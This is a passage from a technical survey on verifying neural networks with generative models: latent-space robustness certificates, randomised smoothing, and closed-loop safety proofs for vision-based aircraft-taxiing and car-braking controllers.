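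One way to recover a small latent space is to put a flow inside a VAE. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* proposes a hybrid in which the VAE compresses the input and a uniformly scaling flow models the distribution of the compressed vectors. A verifier could then run the flow and the decoder in sequence, with far fewer latent dimensions than pixels. The ranking by density would hold only among the compressed vectors, because the decoder can stretch some parts of the space more than others. The probability of a latent region would still be exact, which is enough to bound Q(U).

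## Verifying changes of pose, style and weather through latent directions

Many questions about a network concern one input rather than a whole distribution. The owner of a face classifier may want to know whether its output changes when the person turns their head, and a car maker may ask whether a steering network would steer the same way in fog. A generative model can learn from examples how to turn a photograph of a clear street into one of a foggy street, a change for which nobody has a formula.

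The usual method uses an encoder E to turn the input x into a latent vector E(x). The engineer chooses a small set of latent vectors around E(x), such as a ball, a box or a line segment. The generator decodes these into a perturbation set of variations of x, and the verifier checks f on all of them. The result covers only variations of one input, so it doesn't bound Q(U).

### When the copy differs from the original

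A decoder rarely reconstructs x exactly from E(x). The verifier's proof then covers variations of an imperfect copy, and those variations may not include x itself.

In the small example, the generator is G(z) = (z, |z|), and the property requires the two inputs to sum to at most 3. Suppose the engineer starts from the input (1.4, 1.8), which violates the property because its sum is 3.2. An encoder that keeps only the first number gives z = 1.4, which decodes to (1.4, 1.4), with a sum of 2.8. A verifier can then prove that the property holds for every z between 1.3 and 1.5, even though the engineer's original input violates it.

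Running f on x itself would catch this case, but not a failure on a real input close to x. The engineer could also add the difference x − G(E(x)) to every generated image. This puts x back into the set and adds almost no computation to the verification, because the difference is a constant. But the correction is exact only at the starting point. In pictures of a turning head, the restored details would stay where they were while the head moved.

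The difficulty disappears when the decoder is part of the deployed system. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) verifies an encoder, a decoder and a task network together, for wireless systems that transmit learned features instead of full data. The task network in these systems receives the decoder's output, so the proof should include any distortion the decoder introduces.

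### Learned perturbation sets

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, asked what conditions a learned perturbation set must satisfy before anyone should rely on it. They train on pairs of an input x and a perturbed version x̃, such as the same room in different light. The generator receives x as well as the latent vector, so it only has to learn the change. They say this avoids the usual blurriness of VAEs.

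They use a conditional VAE. From x, a prior network computes a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each latent number. The perturbation set is

S(x) = {G(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε},

where ‖u‖ is the length of u and the user chooses the radius ε. Wong and Kolter define two desirable properties:

- **Necessary subset:** S(x) contains an image within a distance δ of x̃. This matters for worst-case checks, which are worth little if the set misses the changes that really occur.
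- **Sufficient likelihood:** a random draw from the set gives x̃ at least a stated average likelihood. This matters when an engineer samples from the set to produce extra training data.

They proved that a well-trained conditional VAE has both. Suppose that, for a given pair, the average log-likelihood of the reconstruction is at least R, and the KL divergence between the encoder's output and the prior is at most half of K₁ + … + K_k, with one term for each latent number. Then some u exists with

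‖u‖ ≤ B·r + √(K₁ + … + K_k)

‖G(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) − x̃‖² ≤ −(2R + m·log 2π)/(1 − α).

Here m is the number of pixel values, r is the radius of a ball that contains a fraction 1 − α of the probability mass of a k-dimensional Gaussian, and B is a constant that depends on the K terms. If reconstruction is perfect, R equals −(m/2)·log 2π and the distance bound is zero.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that even the largest set Wong and Kolter used contains a good match for a typical corrupted image. In one experiment with 12 common corruptions of small colour photographs, including fog and blur, the average KL divergence on the test set was 69.3. For a typical pair, the square root in the theorem is therefore at least √(2 × 69.3), or 11.8, on its own. Wong and Kolter used smaller radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the latent encodings.

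Wong and Kolter provide better evidence by searching the set S(x) for the closest match to each held-out corrupted image. They found an average error of 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on pixels between 0 and 1, the typical difference is about 0.07 per pixel. The match is fairly close, but a proof about S(x) would still not cover the corrupted image itself. S(x) may not contain the original x either, because the generator is trained to produce perturbed versions of it.

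Wong and Kolter used the sets mainly for training. At radius 10.2, a classifier trained on the worst images an attack could find in the set kept 55.6% accuracy under attack. One trained only on the corrupted photographs kept 17.8%. Both figures are upper limits on worst-case accuracy rather than proven values, because attacks can miss failures.

### Refining the sigmoid only where necessary

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues placed a conditional VAE of this kind in front of a classifier and proved statements about every latent vector in the set (*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, 2022). They call the approach neural-symbolic because a learned network forms part of a logical specification. Robey, a co-author, also describes the work in his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

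Their generators ended in one sigmoid per pixel value, which meant 784 for handwritten digits and 3,072 for small colour photographs. A verifier can enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines, but the gap between the lines includes outputs that the sigmoid never produces, so the verifier may return a spurious counterexample. Tools of the time usually could not continue from there. Enclosing every sigmoid tightly from the start was possible but slow.

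Wu and colleagues adapted a technique from software verification called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Enclose every sigmoid between two lines and run an ordinary verifier, in this case Marabou.
2. If the verifier completes a proof, stop. The enclosure contains everything the real network can do, so the proof also holds for the real network.
3. If it returns a counterexample, compare each sigmoid's output in that counterexample with the true value for its input. If they all agree, the counterexample is genuine.
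4. Otherwise, add a bent line that touches the sigmoid at that input and excludes the false output. Then run the verifier again.

For example, if the input to one sigmoid lies between 0 and 4, the straight line under the curve runs from 0.5 to 0.982. At an input of 1, the line allows a pixel value of 0.62, but the true value is 0.731. If a counterexample uses 0.62, the algorithm replaces the line with two segments that meet at (1, 0.731). This also tightens the limit at other inputs. At an input of 2, the lowest permitted value rises from 0.74 to 0.81, closer to the true value of 0.88.

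Two segments are always enough to exclude a false point. The algorithm adds at most 30 bent lines in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round, so it refines only the sigmoids that let false points through.

Wu and colleagues increased the latent radius δ in steps of 0.02 until the verifier failed or reached the 20-minute time limit. Across ten pairs of generators and classifiers, refinement raised the average certified radius by 5% to 13% over branch and bound with fixed lines. For sheared digits and the smallest networks, the average rose from 0.139 to 0.157. The best average for foggy photographs was 0.287. These gains are modest, and the networks were small, with one hidden layer of 200 or 400 units in the digit generators.

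A second experiment counted how many of 100 correctly classified images the method could certify at fixed radii:

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Photographs, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Photographs, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Each change has its own generator, so a radius of 0.5 may correspond to a large rotation but a slight brightening. The verifier may also have failed to certify some images because it ran out of time. The results therefore do not establish that the digit classifier is much weaker against rotation than against brightness.

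The radii are small compared with the variation that the generators learned. Each generator had eight latent numbers, scaled so that the prior is a standard Gaussian. Even if the set with δ = 0.5 is a cube, it holds only about 0.05% of the prior, and a ball of the same radius holds far less. The training strengths ran from 0.2 to 1 for shear and from 1 to 6 for blur, so those generators were never trained to produce an unaltered digit, and the centre of the set isn't the original image. A certificate for shear therefore covers a narrow range of sheared digits around the prior mean, and probably excludes the digit the engineer started with.

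Certification can reveal differences between classifiers with similar average accuracy. On digits from the shear generator, two classifiers trained in different ways had accuracies of 78.7% and 79.5%. At δ = 0.1, the method certified 37.0% of the test images for the first and 73.8% for the second.

### Leaving the decoder out of the proof

In 2023, Hanspal and Lomuscio avoided the cost of the decoder with the invertible layer described earlier, which they call an encoding head. The verifier runs it backwards from a set of latent vectors to the features of f. They define three kinds of set:

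- **Segment:** the straight line between the encodings of two images, such as a face and its mirror image.
- **Axis:** an interval along one latent number that training has tied to a single attribute or movement, for instance from no glasses at 0 to glasses at 1.
- **Region:** a box that extends by ε in every latent direction around the encoding of one image.

The head also keeps the original image x in the verified set even when the decoder reconstructs it poorly. Because the head is invertible, the features that f computed from x can be recovered exactly from the encoding of x. A proof also covers any other real photograph whose encoding falls inside the set. This is an advantage over methods that verify only decoded images.

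Poor reconstruction is a problem when the verifier finds a violation. The violation is a set of features, and f may not produce those features when it processes the decoded image. Only 34% of the counterexamples for celebrity faces still fooled the network after decoding, compared with 85% for traffic signs. A short gradient search starting from the failed counterexamples raised these figures to 100% for faces and 92% for signs.

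The main comparison used a gender classifier and 100 segments between faces and their mirror images. The conventional method verified a decoder followed by the whole classifier.

| Part verified | Activations | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Average time for a safe result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and classifier | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder and classifier | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
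| ResNet-18 decoder and classifier | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none |
| Invertible head, late split | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Invertible head, early split | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The time saved is large, but the higher number of safe results doesn't mean the classifier is more robust, because the methods check different sets. A linear classifier that gives two feature vectors the same label gives that label to every point on the line between them. With only 64 activations left, the late split is close to this case, so 99 safe results out of 100 are unsurprising. The early split is a more demanding test because the proof covers more of the classifier.

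The proofs apply to every latent vector in the set, but few real images will have encodings exactly on a segment. Hanspal and Lomuscio rendered objects in intermediate poses and found that their encodings usually lay close to the segment but not exactly on it. A Region would allow for such deviations, but Regions were much harder to verify. With 32 latent numbers, the largest ε for which they could prove the property was 0.01, and they could do so for fewer than 10% of the images. The Axis results were better, and for many images the verifier could prove the property over almost the whole range of an attribute's latent number.

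The head needs features that still contain enough information to redraw the image. The last layers of a classifier may have discarded the pose or the background, so the engineer may have to split the network earlier or retrain it together with the head.

### Finding directions that change one thing

GCERT (Yuan et al., 2023) keeps the generator in the proof but is designed to make the latent directions more meaningful. Each direction should change one thing ("independence") and change it gradually ("continuity").

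For independence, they use the Jacobian J(z), the matrix of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every latent number. A small step Δz changes the image by about J(z)Δz, and the squared size of that change is

Δzᵀ J(z)ᵀ J(z) Δz.

Yuan and colleagues split J(z)ᵀJ(z) into a low-rank matrix and a noise matrix. The singular vectors of the low-rank matrix are perpendicular directions that visibly change the image, while the remaining directions barely change it. To alter only the eyes, they compute a direction from the pixels around the eyes and project it onto the directions that leave the rest of the face unchanged. They found about 35 usable directions for large portraits but only two to four for CIFAR-10 photographs.

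Perpendicular directions do not always control separate attributes. If most bearded people in the training data also have short hair, one direction may change both beard and hair length. The Jacobian describes only small steps from z, so a direction that turns a head at first may do something else farther from z.

For continuity, they add a penalty to the generator's training. Each step picks two latent vectors, z₀ and z₁, and a point a fraction λ of the way between them. The penalty is

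‖λ·G(z₁) + (1 − λ)·G(z₀) − G(z₀ + λ(z₁ − z₀))‖.

The published formula has a minus sign before the second term, which appears to be a misprint. The penalty discourages sudden jumps, but it is zero when the middle image is a cross-fade of the two end images, which for a turning head would be a double exposure. The ordinary training loss counteracts this by rewarding realistic images, so the result depends on the balance between the penalty and that loss.

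Yuan and colleagues tested the balance on images they had rotated, shifted, scaled or sheared. They sampled points between pairs of latent vectors and checked that the change never exceeded the difference between the two ends. All 10,000 checks passed. This is good evidence that the balance holds for simple geometric changes, but they made no equivalent measurement for weather or facial expressions.

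The GCERT paper describes the resulting certification as sound and complete, meaning that the latent segment contains every intended variation and nothing else. This assumes that G can output every variation, but there may be no latent vector that produces a digit rotated by exactly 20 degrees. The same problem affects the paper's comparison with DeepG, a tool that encloses true mathematical rotations. GCERT's pixel ranges were about 40% narrower, but they enclose the generator's version of a rotation and are no improvement if they miss the true one.

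GCERT begins by computing z = G⁻¹(x) for the starting image x, which assumes that G can reproduce x exactly. With a GAN, however, the engineer has to search for a latent vector whose image resembles x, and the proof applies to that image rather than to x. The weather generators avoid this search because they take the photograph itself as input, along with a number for the strength of the rain or fog.

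The verifier used with GCERT determines whether the result is a probability. With an exact verifier, the result applies to every point on the segment. Yuan and colleagues used one to find how far they could rotate a digit before its classification changed. The average was 41 degrees for a plain three-layer network and 90 degrees for a six-layer network trained on transformed digits.

For face recognition, they used the method for lines described earlier to compute the share of each segment on which the answer stayed the same. Changes to the eyes, including added glasses, had the largest effect, with a share between 60.3% and 69.7%. For changes in hair colour, the share was between 95.0% and 98.1%.

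For a steering network tested on 500 road scenes, a faster, incomplete verifier proved that the decision stayed the same for 97.5% of the scenes in light rain and 61.7% in heavy fog. The remaining scenes may include real failures as well as cases where the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove this.

### Smoothing in latent space

Randomised smoothing can handle much larger networks because it only needs to run them. In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to study concept bottleneck models, which predict named attributes such as wing colour before they predict a label. They used generators including StyleGAN and classifiers based on ResNet-50.

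The method replaces f with a smoothed classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy latent vectors:

f̂(z) = the most probable label of f(G(z + η)), where each number in η is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

Let p_A be the probability of the winning label and p_B that of the runner-up. Moving z by a distance R can reduce the first probability to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − R/σ) and raise the second to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + R/σ). The winner therefore cannot change within the radius

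R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.128.

The certificate holds for every latent vector within that distance, not just on average. It is uncertain because p_A and p_B can't be computed exactly for networks of this size. Zhang and colleagues estimated them from 1,000 samples and used conservative bounds, so each certificate holds with 95% confidence.

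More importantly, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier f̂, not to the ordinary classifier f. On generated pictures of birds, latent changes of size 0.1 altered the ordinary classifier's label 42% of the time. The smoothed classifier, with σ = 0.1, kept the expected label for 82% of the pictures and had an average certified radius of 0.103 on them. An engineer who wants the guarantee must therefore deploy the smoothed classifier, which needs a latent vector as input and must run the generator many times for each decision.

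The number of samples also limits the radius. On an easier set of ten classes, the average radius at σ = 0.1 was 0.246 for both kinds of classifier, with no measurable variation between groups of images. Apparently the classifiers gave almost all the samples for an image the same label, and 1,000 samples are too few to establish a larger radius, however stable the classifier is.

Zhang and colleagues also smoothed over the generator's concepts by flipping each one at random with a fixed probability. For the birds, the average certified number of flips was below 0.01, so almost no picture had a guarantee against even one flipped concept. On the ten-class set, the average was between one and three.

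All the test images came from the generator, so each had a known latent vector and there was no reconstruction error. The expected label was the one both classifiers had given, even if it was wrong. To certify a real photograph in this way, an engineer would first have to find a latent vector for it, and the certificate would apply to the generator's copy of the photograph.

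## Generators that stand in for a camera in a control loop

A controller for a car or an aircraft acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next camera image. Proving such a system safe requires knowing which images can arise in each physical situation. Engineers have good equations for how a vehicle moves, but none that turn its position into pixels, so a conditional generator can be used to do that instead.

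### From physical state to image

A conditional generator takes a physical state s and a latent vector z and returns an image G(s, z). The state holds quantities such as the distance to an obstacle or the angle of the vehicle. The latents account for whatever else affects the image, such as the light or worn paint. Feeding the image to a controller f gives a composed network f(G(s, z)) that turns a state and a few latents into an action. The verifier then searches perhaps four inputs instead of hundreds or thousands of pixels, and the user can write the safety rule in metres and degrees.

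The generator takes the state as an input, so the correct answer for each generated image is known. Fijalkow and Gupta had to train a separate GAN for each digit to label their generated images, which would be impossible for a distance that varies continuously.

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, applied the idea to a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. The state was that distance and the car's angle to the marker. They trained a decoder on 10,000 driving-simulator pictures, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, and divided the states into 400 cells. For each cell, they used the dReal solver to try to prove that the estimate was within 0.25 metres of the true distance for every state in the cell.

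dReal found a proof for 218 cells, a counterexample for 56 and no answer for 126. This took 208 hours, although the perception network had a single hidden layer of 64 units. A counterexample here is a distance and an angle, so an engineer can see where the network fails without looking at the image. The failures clustered close to the line at negative angles and far from it at positive ones.

That decoder had no latents, so each state had exactly one image. In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues put gaps of varying width in some of the painted lines and trained a conditional VAE with one latent number for the gap. They had to keep the encoder very small, because otherwise changing the latent also changed the apparent position of the car. With the tolerance raised to 0.5 metres, dReal proved 89 of 242 cells, refuted 88 and left 65 unresolved. These checks covered only latent values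 from −0.1 to 0.1. If the latent had the usual standard Gaussian distribution, that range contains 8% of the probability, so most of the learned variation in the gaps went unchecked.

Neither experiment included a control loop. A proof that every estimate is within 0.25 metres does not show that a car steering by those estimates stays in its lane.

### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, closed the loop. Their system steers a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. Software shrinks each picture from a camera on the wing to 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. A network reads the picture and estimates p, the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and θ, the error in its heading. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle:

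φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

In each time step Δt, the aircraft moves according to

p ← p + v·Δt·sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ,

where v is its speed and L is the 5 metres between its front and back wheels. Katz and colleagues wanted to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway, which extends 10 metres to either side of the centre line, and that the controller guides it towards the centre.

They trained a conditional GAN on 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, each labelled with p and θ. Two latent variables, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, were meant to capture the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

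This GAN was convolutional, and most verifiers of the time required plain layers with ReLU units. Katz and colleagues therefore needed a simpler generator, with four hidden layers of 256 units. Training it against the GAN's existing discriminator went badly. The small network produced only views of the gaps between dashes, a failure known as mode collapse. Distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one, worked much better. For N random pairs of latent vector and state, they minimised

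(1/N) · Σ ‖G_large(z, s) − G_small(z, s)‖₁ − 0.007 · D(G_small(z, s), s).

The first term is the total pixel difference between the two networks' images. D is the discriminator's estimate of whether an image is real, and it is included with a small weight to push the small network slightly towards realistic images. The proofs concern only the small network, so they don't cover any detail lost in copying.

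### Following the loop through time

Katz and colleagues divided the states into a 128-by-128 grid of 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a branch-and-bound search to find the smallest and largest steering angles possible across all states in the cell and all permitted latents. They then used the equations of motion to turn these limits into a rectangle of possible next states, and counted every cell that overlapped the rectangle as reachable.

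A one-dimensional example shows what this costs in precision. Suppose a vehicle is s metres from the centre line and the generated image leads f to estimate the offset as s + 0.5z, with z between −1 and 1. At each step the vehicle corrects half the estimated offset, so its new offset is

s − 0.5(s + 0.5z) = 0.5s − 0.25z.

From a cell between 4 and 5 metres, the vehicle can reach offsets between 1.75 and 2.75 metres. The grid method computes a wider range, from 1.25 to 3.25 metres, because it treats the state and the correction as independent. The correction also lies between 1.75 and 2.75 metres, so the method subtracts the largest correction from the smallest offset (4 − 2.75 = 1.25) and the smallest correction from the largest offset (5 − 1.75 = 3.25).

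The excess adds up over time. If the vehicle starts anywhere within 10 metres of the centre, its true offset shrinks towards a range of ±0.5 metres, whatever values the latents take. With cells 1 metre wide, the computed range stops shrinking at ±3 metres. With cells 10 centimetres wide, it shrinks to about ±0.7 metres. Both results are sound, but the finer grid gives a more useful one.

To check that the aircraft stays on the runway, the program marks every cell beyond the edge and then repeatedly marks any cell from which a marked one is reachable. The remaining cells are safe, and they covered every position on the runway as long as the heading error was reasonably small. Cells near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards were marked. This doesn't prove that the aircraft would leave the runway from those cells, but it probably doesn't have room to turn.

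For the other property, Katz and colleagues started with all positions on the runway and heading errors of up to 10 degrees. The set of reachable states shrank for 16 seconds to a small region around the centre line and then stopped changing. As long as the camera keeps supplying images that the generator can produce, the aircraft will therefore stay in that region at every later step, which no finite number of simulated runs could establish.

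### The share of the latents that the proof covers

In early results, the generator often produced artefacts when a latent was near the edge of its range. Katz and colleagues therefore restricted both latents to between −0.8 and 0.8, which barely affected how closely the generator could match the training images. This keeps 1.6/2, or 80%, of the probability for each uniform latent. The latents are independent, so the verified box holds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the latent distribution.

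If the restricted network is treated as the generator, the proof covers every image it can produce. This is reasonable when the discarded images are mostly defective, although nobody showed that all of them are. For the generator as originally trained, a proof about a single image does not cover 36% of the probability.

Over a whole journey, the share depends on how the latents change. The controller updates the steering once a second. If the latents were redrawn at each update, the chance that 16 seconds of images all came from the verified box would be 0.64^16, or about 0.08%. If they were drawn once and kept fixed, it would be 64%. Katz and colleagues did not specify a distribution over sequences of latents. They did not need one, because the proof covers any sequence inside the box, including both of these cases.

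### Braking for an obstacle

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling* (Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak, 2025) verifies the taxiing system and adds a harder problem, in which a car approaching a stationary obstacle has to stop before reaching it. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes the car problem in detail and solves the part that the first paper left open.

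The state is the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed. One network uses a 32-by-32-pixel image to estimate the distance, and another turns that estimate and the true speed into a braking command, 20 times a second. In the greyscale version, a conditional GAN generates the image from the distance and four latent variables. The starting states cover distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, and a grid divides them into 10,000 cells.

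Cai, Fan and Bak treat several steps of the loop as a single computation instead of bounding each step separately. In the one-dimensional example, this would preserve the formula 0.5s − 0.25z and avoid the wider range, but the verifier would have to bound a much deeper computation. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the method verified 2,669 cells, found crashes in 3,463 and left 3,868 unresolved, using 374 GPU-hours.

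Akinwande and colleagues decided all 10,000 cells, with 6,536 verified and 3,464 falsified. Their procedure tries cheap methods first:

1. Simulate thousands of random starts and latents in each cell. If any of them ends in a crash, the cell counts as falsified, even if other states in it are safe.
2. Bound the states reachable from the cell, one step at a time. This verified 2,208 cells.
3. Tighten the bounds and split the cell into smaller pieces, which verified another 551.
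4. Analyse several steps together, as Cai, Fan and Bak do. This verified only three more, and Akinwande and colleagues don't yet know why it helped so little.
5. Work backwards from the crash. The program computes a set containing every state from which a crash is still possible, and checks that the car has avoided this set by some intermediate step. This verified the remaining 3,774.

The full run took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on the cells the earlier method had left unresolved. The verdicts come with a small caveat, because the program computes its bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and doesn't account for every rounding error.

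The number of falsified cells, 3,464, is a poor measure of the network's perception. At full braking the car slows by 7.93 metres per second every second, so from a speed of v it needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop. From 30 metres per second that is 57 metres. In about 32% of the starting grid, the car starts too close to stop in time, so no controller could prevent a crash. The falsified cells make up 34.6% of the grid, and some of the difference arises because a cell on the boundary counts as falsified if any part of it fails.

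The verified cells also cover less than they seem to, because the four latents ran only from −0.01 to 0.01. That box holds about four billionths of the latent distribution if the GAN drew its latents from a standard Gaussian in training, or one hundred-millionth if it drew them uniformly between −1 and 1. Unless the GAN was trained on this narrow range, the proof covers nearly every distance and speed but almost none of the variation in appearance that the GAN learned. The result is still a considerable advance in following a control loop over 238 steps, which is difficult even with a nearly fixed image for each distance.

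### Checking that the generator draws the right distance

These proofs rely on the generator to produce an image that matches its input state. If it draws a car 20 metres away when the input distance is 30 metres, the verifier analyses a loop in which the controller receives an image of the wrong scene.

The VNN-COMP competition's vehicle benchmark, which Cai and Bak proposed with Ali Arjomandbigdeli, tests this for single images, without a controller or motion. Each property holds if the discriminator's distance estimate always stays within a range centred on the requested distance and slightly wider than the range of inputs.

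Ladner and colleagues (2026) found counterexamples to 12 of the 21 properties. Either the generator or the discriminator may be at fault. In both cases, the requested and estimated distances often disagree somewhere within a small range of inputs, which is a reason to check their agreement before relying on a closed-loop proof.

The competition's aircraft benchmark comes from the taxiing study. It uses the composed network of Katz and colleagues, with both latents between −0.8 and 0.8. Verifiers must determine whether the output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula. Once a verifier has proved this for every part of the state space, an engineer can analyse the loop with the linear formulas and margins in place of the network. Several verifiers now solve the whole benchmark, so the image part of the 2021 study has become easy for them.

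### Latents with a physical meaning

A box of GAN latents is hard to interpret because nobody can say which weather or light corresponds to a latent of 0.01, so a user can't tell whether the box is too small. Akinwande and colleagues address this with a generator whose latents are measured physical quantities, which they call a stochastic world model. In their colour version of the braking problem, the only latent is the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so a driver could understand what a proof over that range means.

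They trained the model on 13,056 images from a driving simulator, taken during 240 approaches to the obstacle and each labeled with the distance, speed and sun altitude. The model learned to reproduce each image from these numbers, using a loss that combined pixel error and structural similarity, without a discriminator. Training took about 30 seconds.

The state passes through a linear layer and three upsampling stages, which lay out the scene. The latents act near the end, where they rescale and shift each channel h of the image features:

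(1 + γ(z))·h + β(z).

Here γ and β are linear functions of z plus constants. The state determines the geometry and the latents determine the appearance, and the design uses only operations that standard verifiers can bound. However, the model can only make patterns fade in or out, so it cannot show shadows growing longer as the sun sinks.

Akinwande and colleagues compared each model's images with simulator frames that their own models had not seen in training. The table gives the structural similarity and the root-mean-square pixel error, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

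| Problem | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
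| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the colour world model received the true sun altitude for every frame, while each GAN drew a single image with its latents at the centre of their range. A GAN might match a frame better with other latents, though this matters little for the greyscale braking GAN, whose verified box hardly extends beyond the centre. Cai, Fan and Bak did not publish their training data, so the braking GANs may also have learned from frames recorded under different conditions. Even so, a model with 29,000 parameters does better than one 130 times its size. An error of 0.118 is still about 30 of the 255 steps between black and white, in a simulator that is simpler than a real road.

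Using the world model, Akinwande and colleagues verified 4,677 of the 10,000 colour cells and falsified 3,498 in 550 GPU-hours. The procedure had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. The researchers estimate that a full run would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. Nobody had reported a result for this version at 20 commands a second. The verification problem with the colour GAN did not fit in the memory of an H100 graphics processor.

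To get these results, they also replaced part of the network under test. The published system estimates distance with an attention network, which current methods bound poorly, so they trained a convolutional network instead. In a separate test with about 10 GPU-hours for each network, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the published size. The attention network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the convolutional one, so an engineer may have to choose between accuracy and ease of verification.

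### Removing the latents

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that latents do more harm than good. Their generator takes only the state and returns a single 96-by-96-pixel image. They tested it on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill and swinging up a pendulum, and later added a braking system.

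For comparison, they verified the same tasks with a conditional GAN, restricting its latents to the range from −0.8 to 0.8, as in earlier work. Because these latents were Gaussian, the box for two latents holds 33% of the distribution, compared with 64% in the earlier work. Even this box was too large for the car on the hill, where the computed range of states grew to cover the whole state space and the verifier could not certify any starting cell. In the later version, the deterministic model gave reachable sets 2 to 637 times smaller than the GAN's from the same starting boxes.

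Smaller sets are an improvement only if the latents represented no real variation in the images. That is true of these tasks, because the simulator draws only one picture for each state. On a road, images taken at the same distance can look different at noon and at dusk, and a proof that uses a deterministic generator does not cover this variation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that large changes in lighting could be a problem for their model.

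Their training method also ties the generator to one controller. Besides pixel errors, the loss penalises differences between the controller's response to the generated image and its response to the original. This makes sense if the aim is to predict how the control loop behaves, and it reduced the deviation between simulated and modelled journeys. But if an engineer changes the controller, the generator may need retraining. Akinwande and colleagues, by contrast, did not adjust their world model to the controller.

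Geng and colleagues also measured what makes their bounds loose. When a starting box spanned 1% of each state variable's range, the generator and controller together caused between 36% and 62% of the excess width on average, depending on the task, and the equations of motion caused the rest. When the box spanned 10%, the networks' share rose to between 83% and 96%. Even with the latents removed, the main difficulty is therefore bounding two image networks over a wide range of states.

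### Which quantities are random

The closed-loop proofs described so far hold for every latent vector in a box, at every step, and give no probability. In one respect this is stronger than a bound on Q(U), since no sequence of images inside the box can break the guarantee. But when a cell fails, the result doesn't show whether failures are common or require a very unlikely sequence of images. For example, a proof for the braking model has to cover sequences in which the sun jumps from the horizon to overhead within a twentieth of a second.

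To compute a probability, an engineer would have to specify how the latents change over time, and the answer can depend heavily on that choice. In the one-dimensional example, the offset eventually stays within 0.5 metres however the latents change. If z is drawn independently from a uniform distribution at every step, errors to the left and right tend to cancel, and the chance of finding the vehicle more than 0.4 metres from the centre is about 0.2%. If z is drawn once from the same distribution and then held fixed, the offset settles at −0.5z and the chance is 20%. Each image's latent has the same distribution in both cases, and a conditional GAN trained on separate images learns nothing about how the latents change from one image to the next.

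Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, introduce probability without having to model these sequences. In their method only the starting state is random. They draw N starting states independently from the distribution of interest, whose formula they don't need to know. For each one, a verifier tries to prove that the vehicle stays safe for K steps with every possible latent vector at every step. If it succeeds for V of them, then with confidence 1 − δ,

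Pr[a random start is safe for K steps] ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

The confidence level is needed because the N starting states are a random sample and might be unrepresentative. The latents are not random in the argument, so the bound holds whether the light flickers or stays constant, as long as the latents stay in their box. To extend the bound from generated images to real ones, Ma and colleagues assume that every real image lies within a fixed distance of a generated one.

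This is the reverse of the guarantee from Dvijotham and colleagues, which covered every value of the conditioning input and treated the latents as random. Which version is better depends on which distribution the engineer knows. An engineer can estimate where vehicles tend to start from records of real journeys, but hardly anyone knows the distribution of an abstract latent.

Assuming worst-case latents can make the bound pessimistic. Suppose the vehicle in the example starts at a uniformly random offset of up to 10 metres and must be within 5 metres after one step. Whenever the starting offset exceeds 9.5 metres, some latent causes a failure, so the method counts 5% of starts as unsafe. If z is also uniformly random, the actual chance of failure is only 1.25%.

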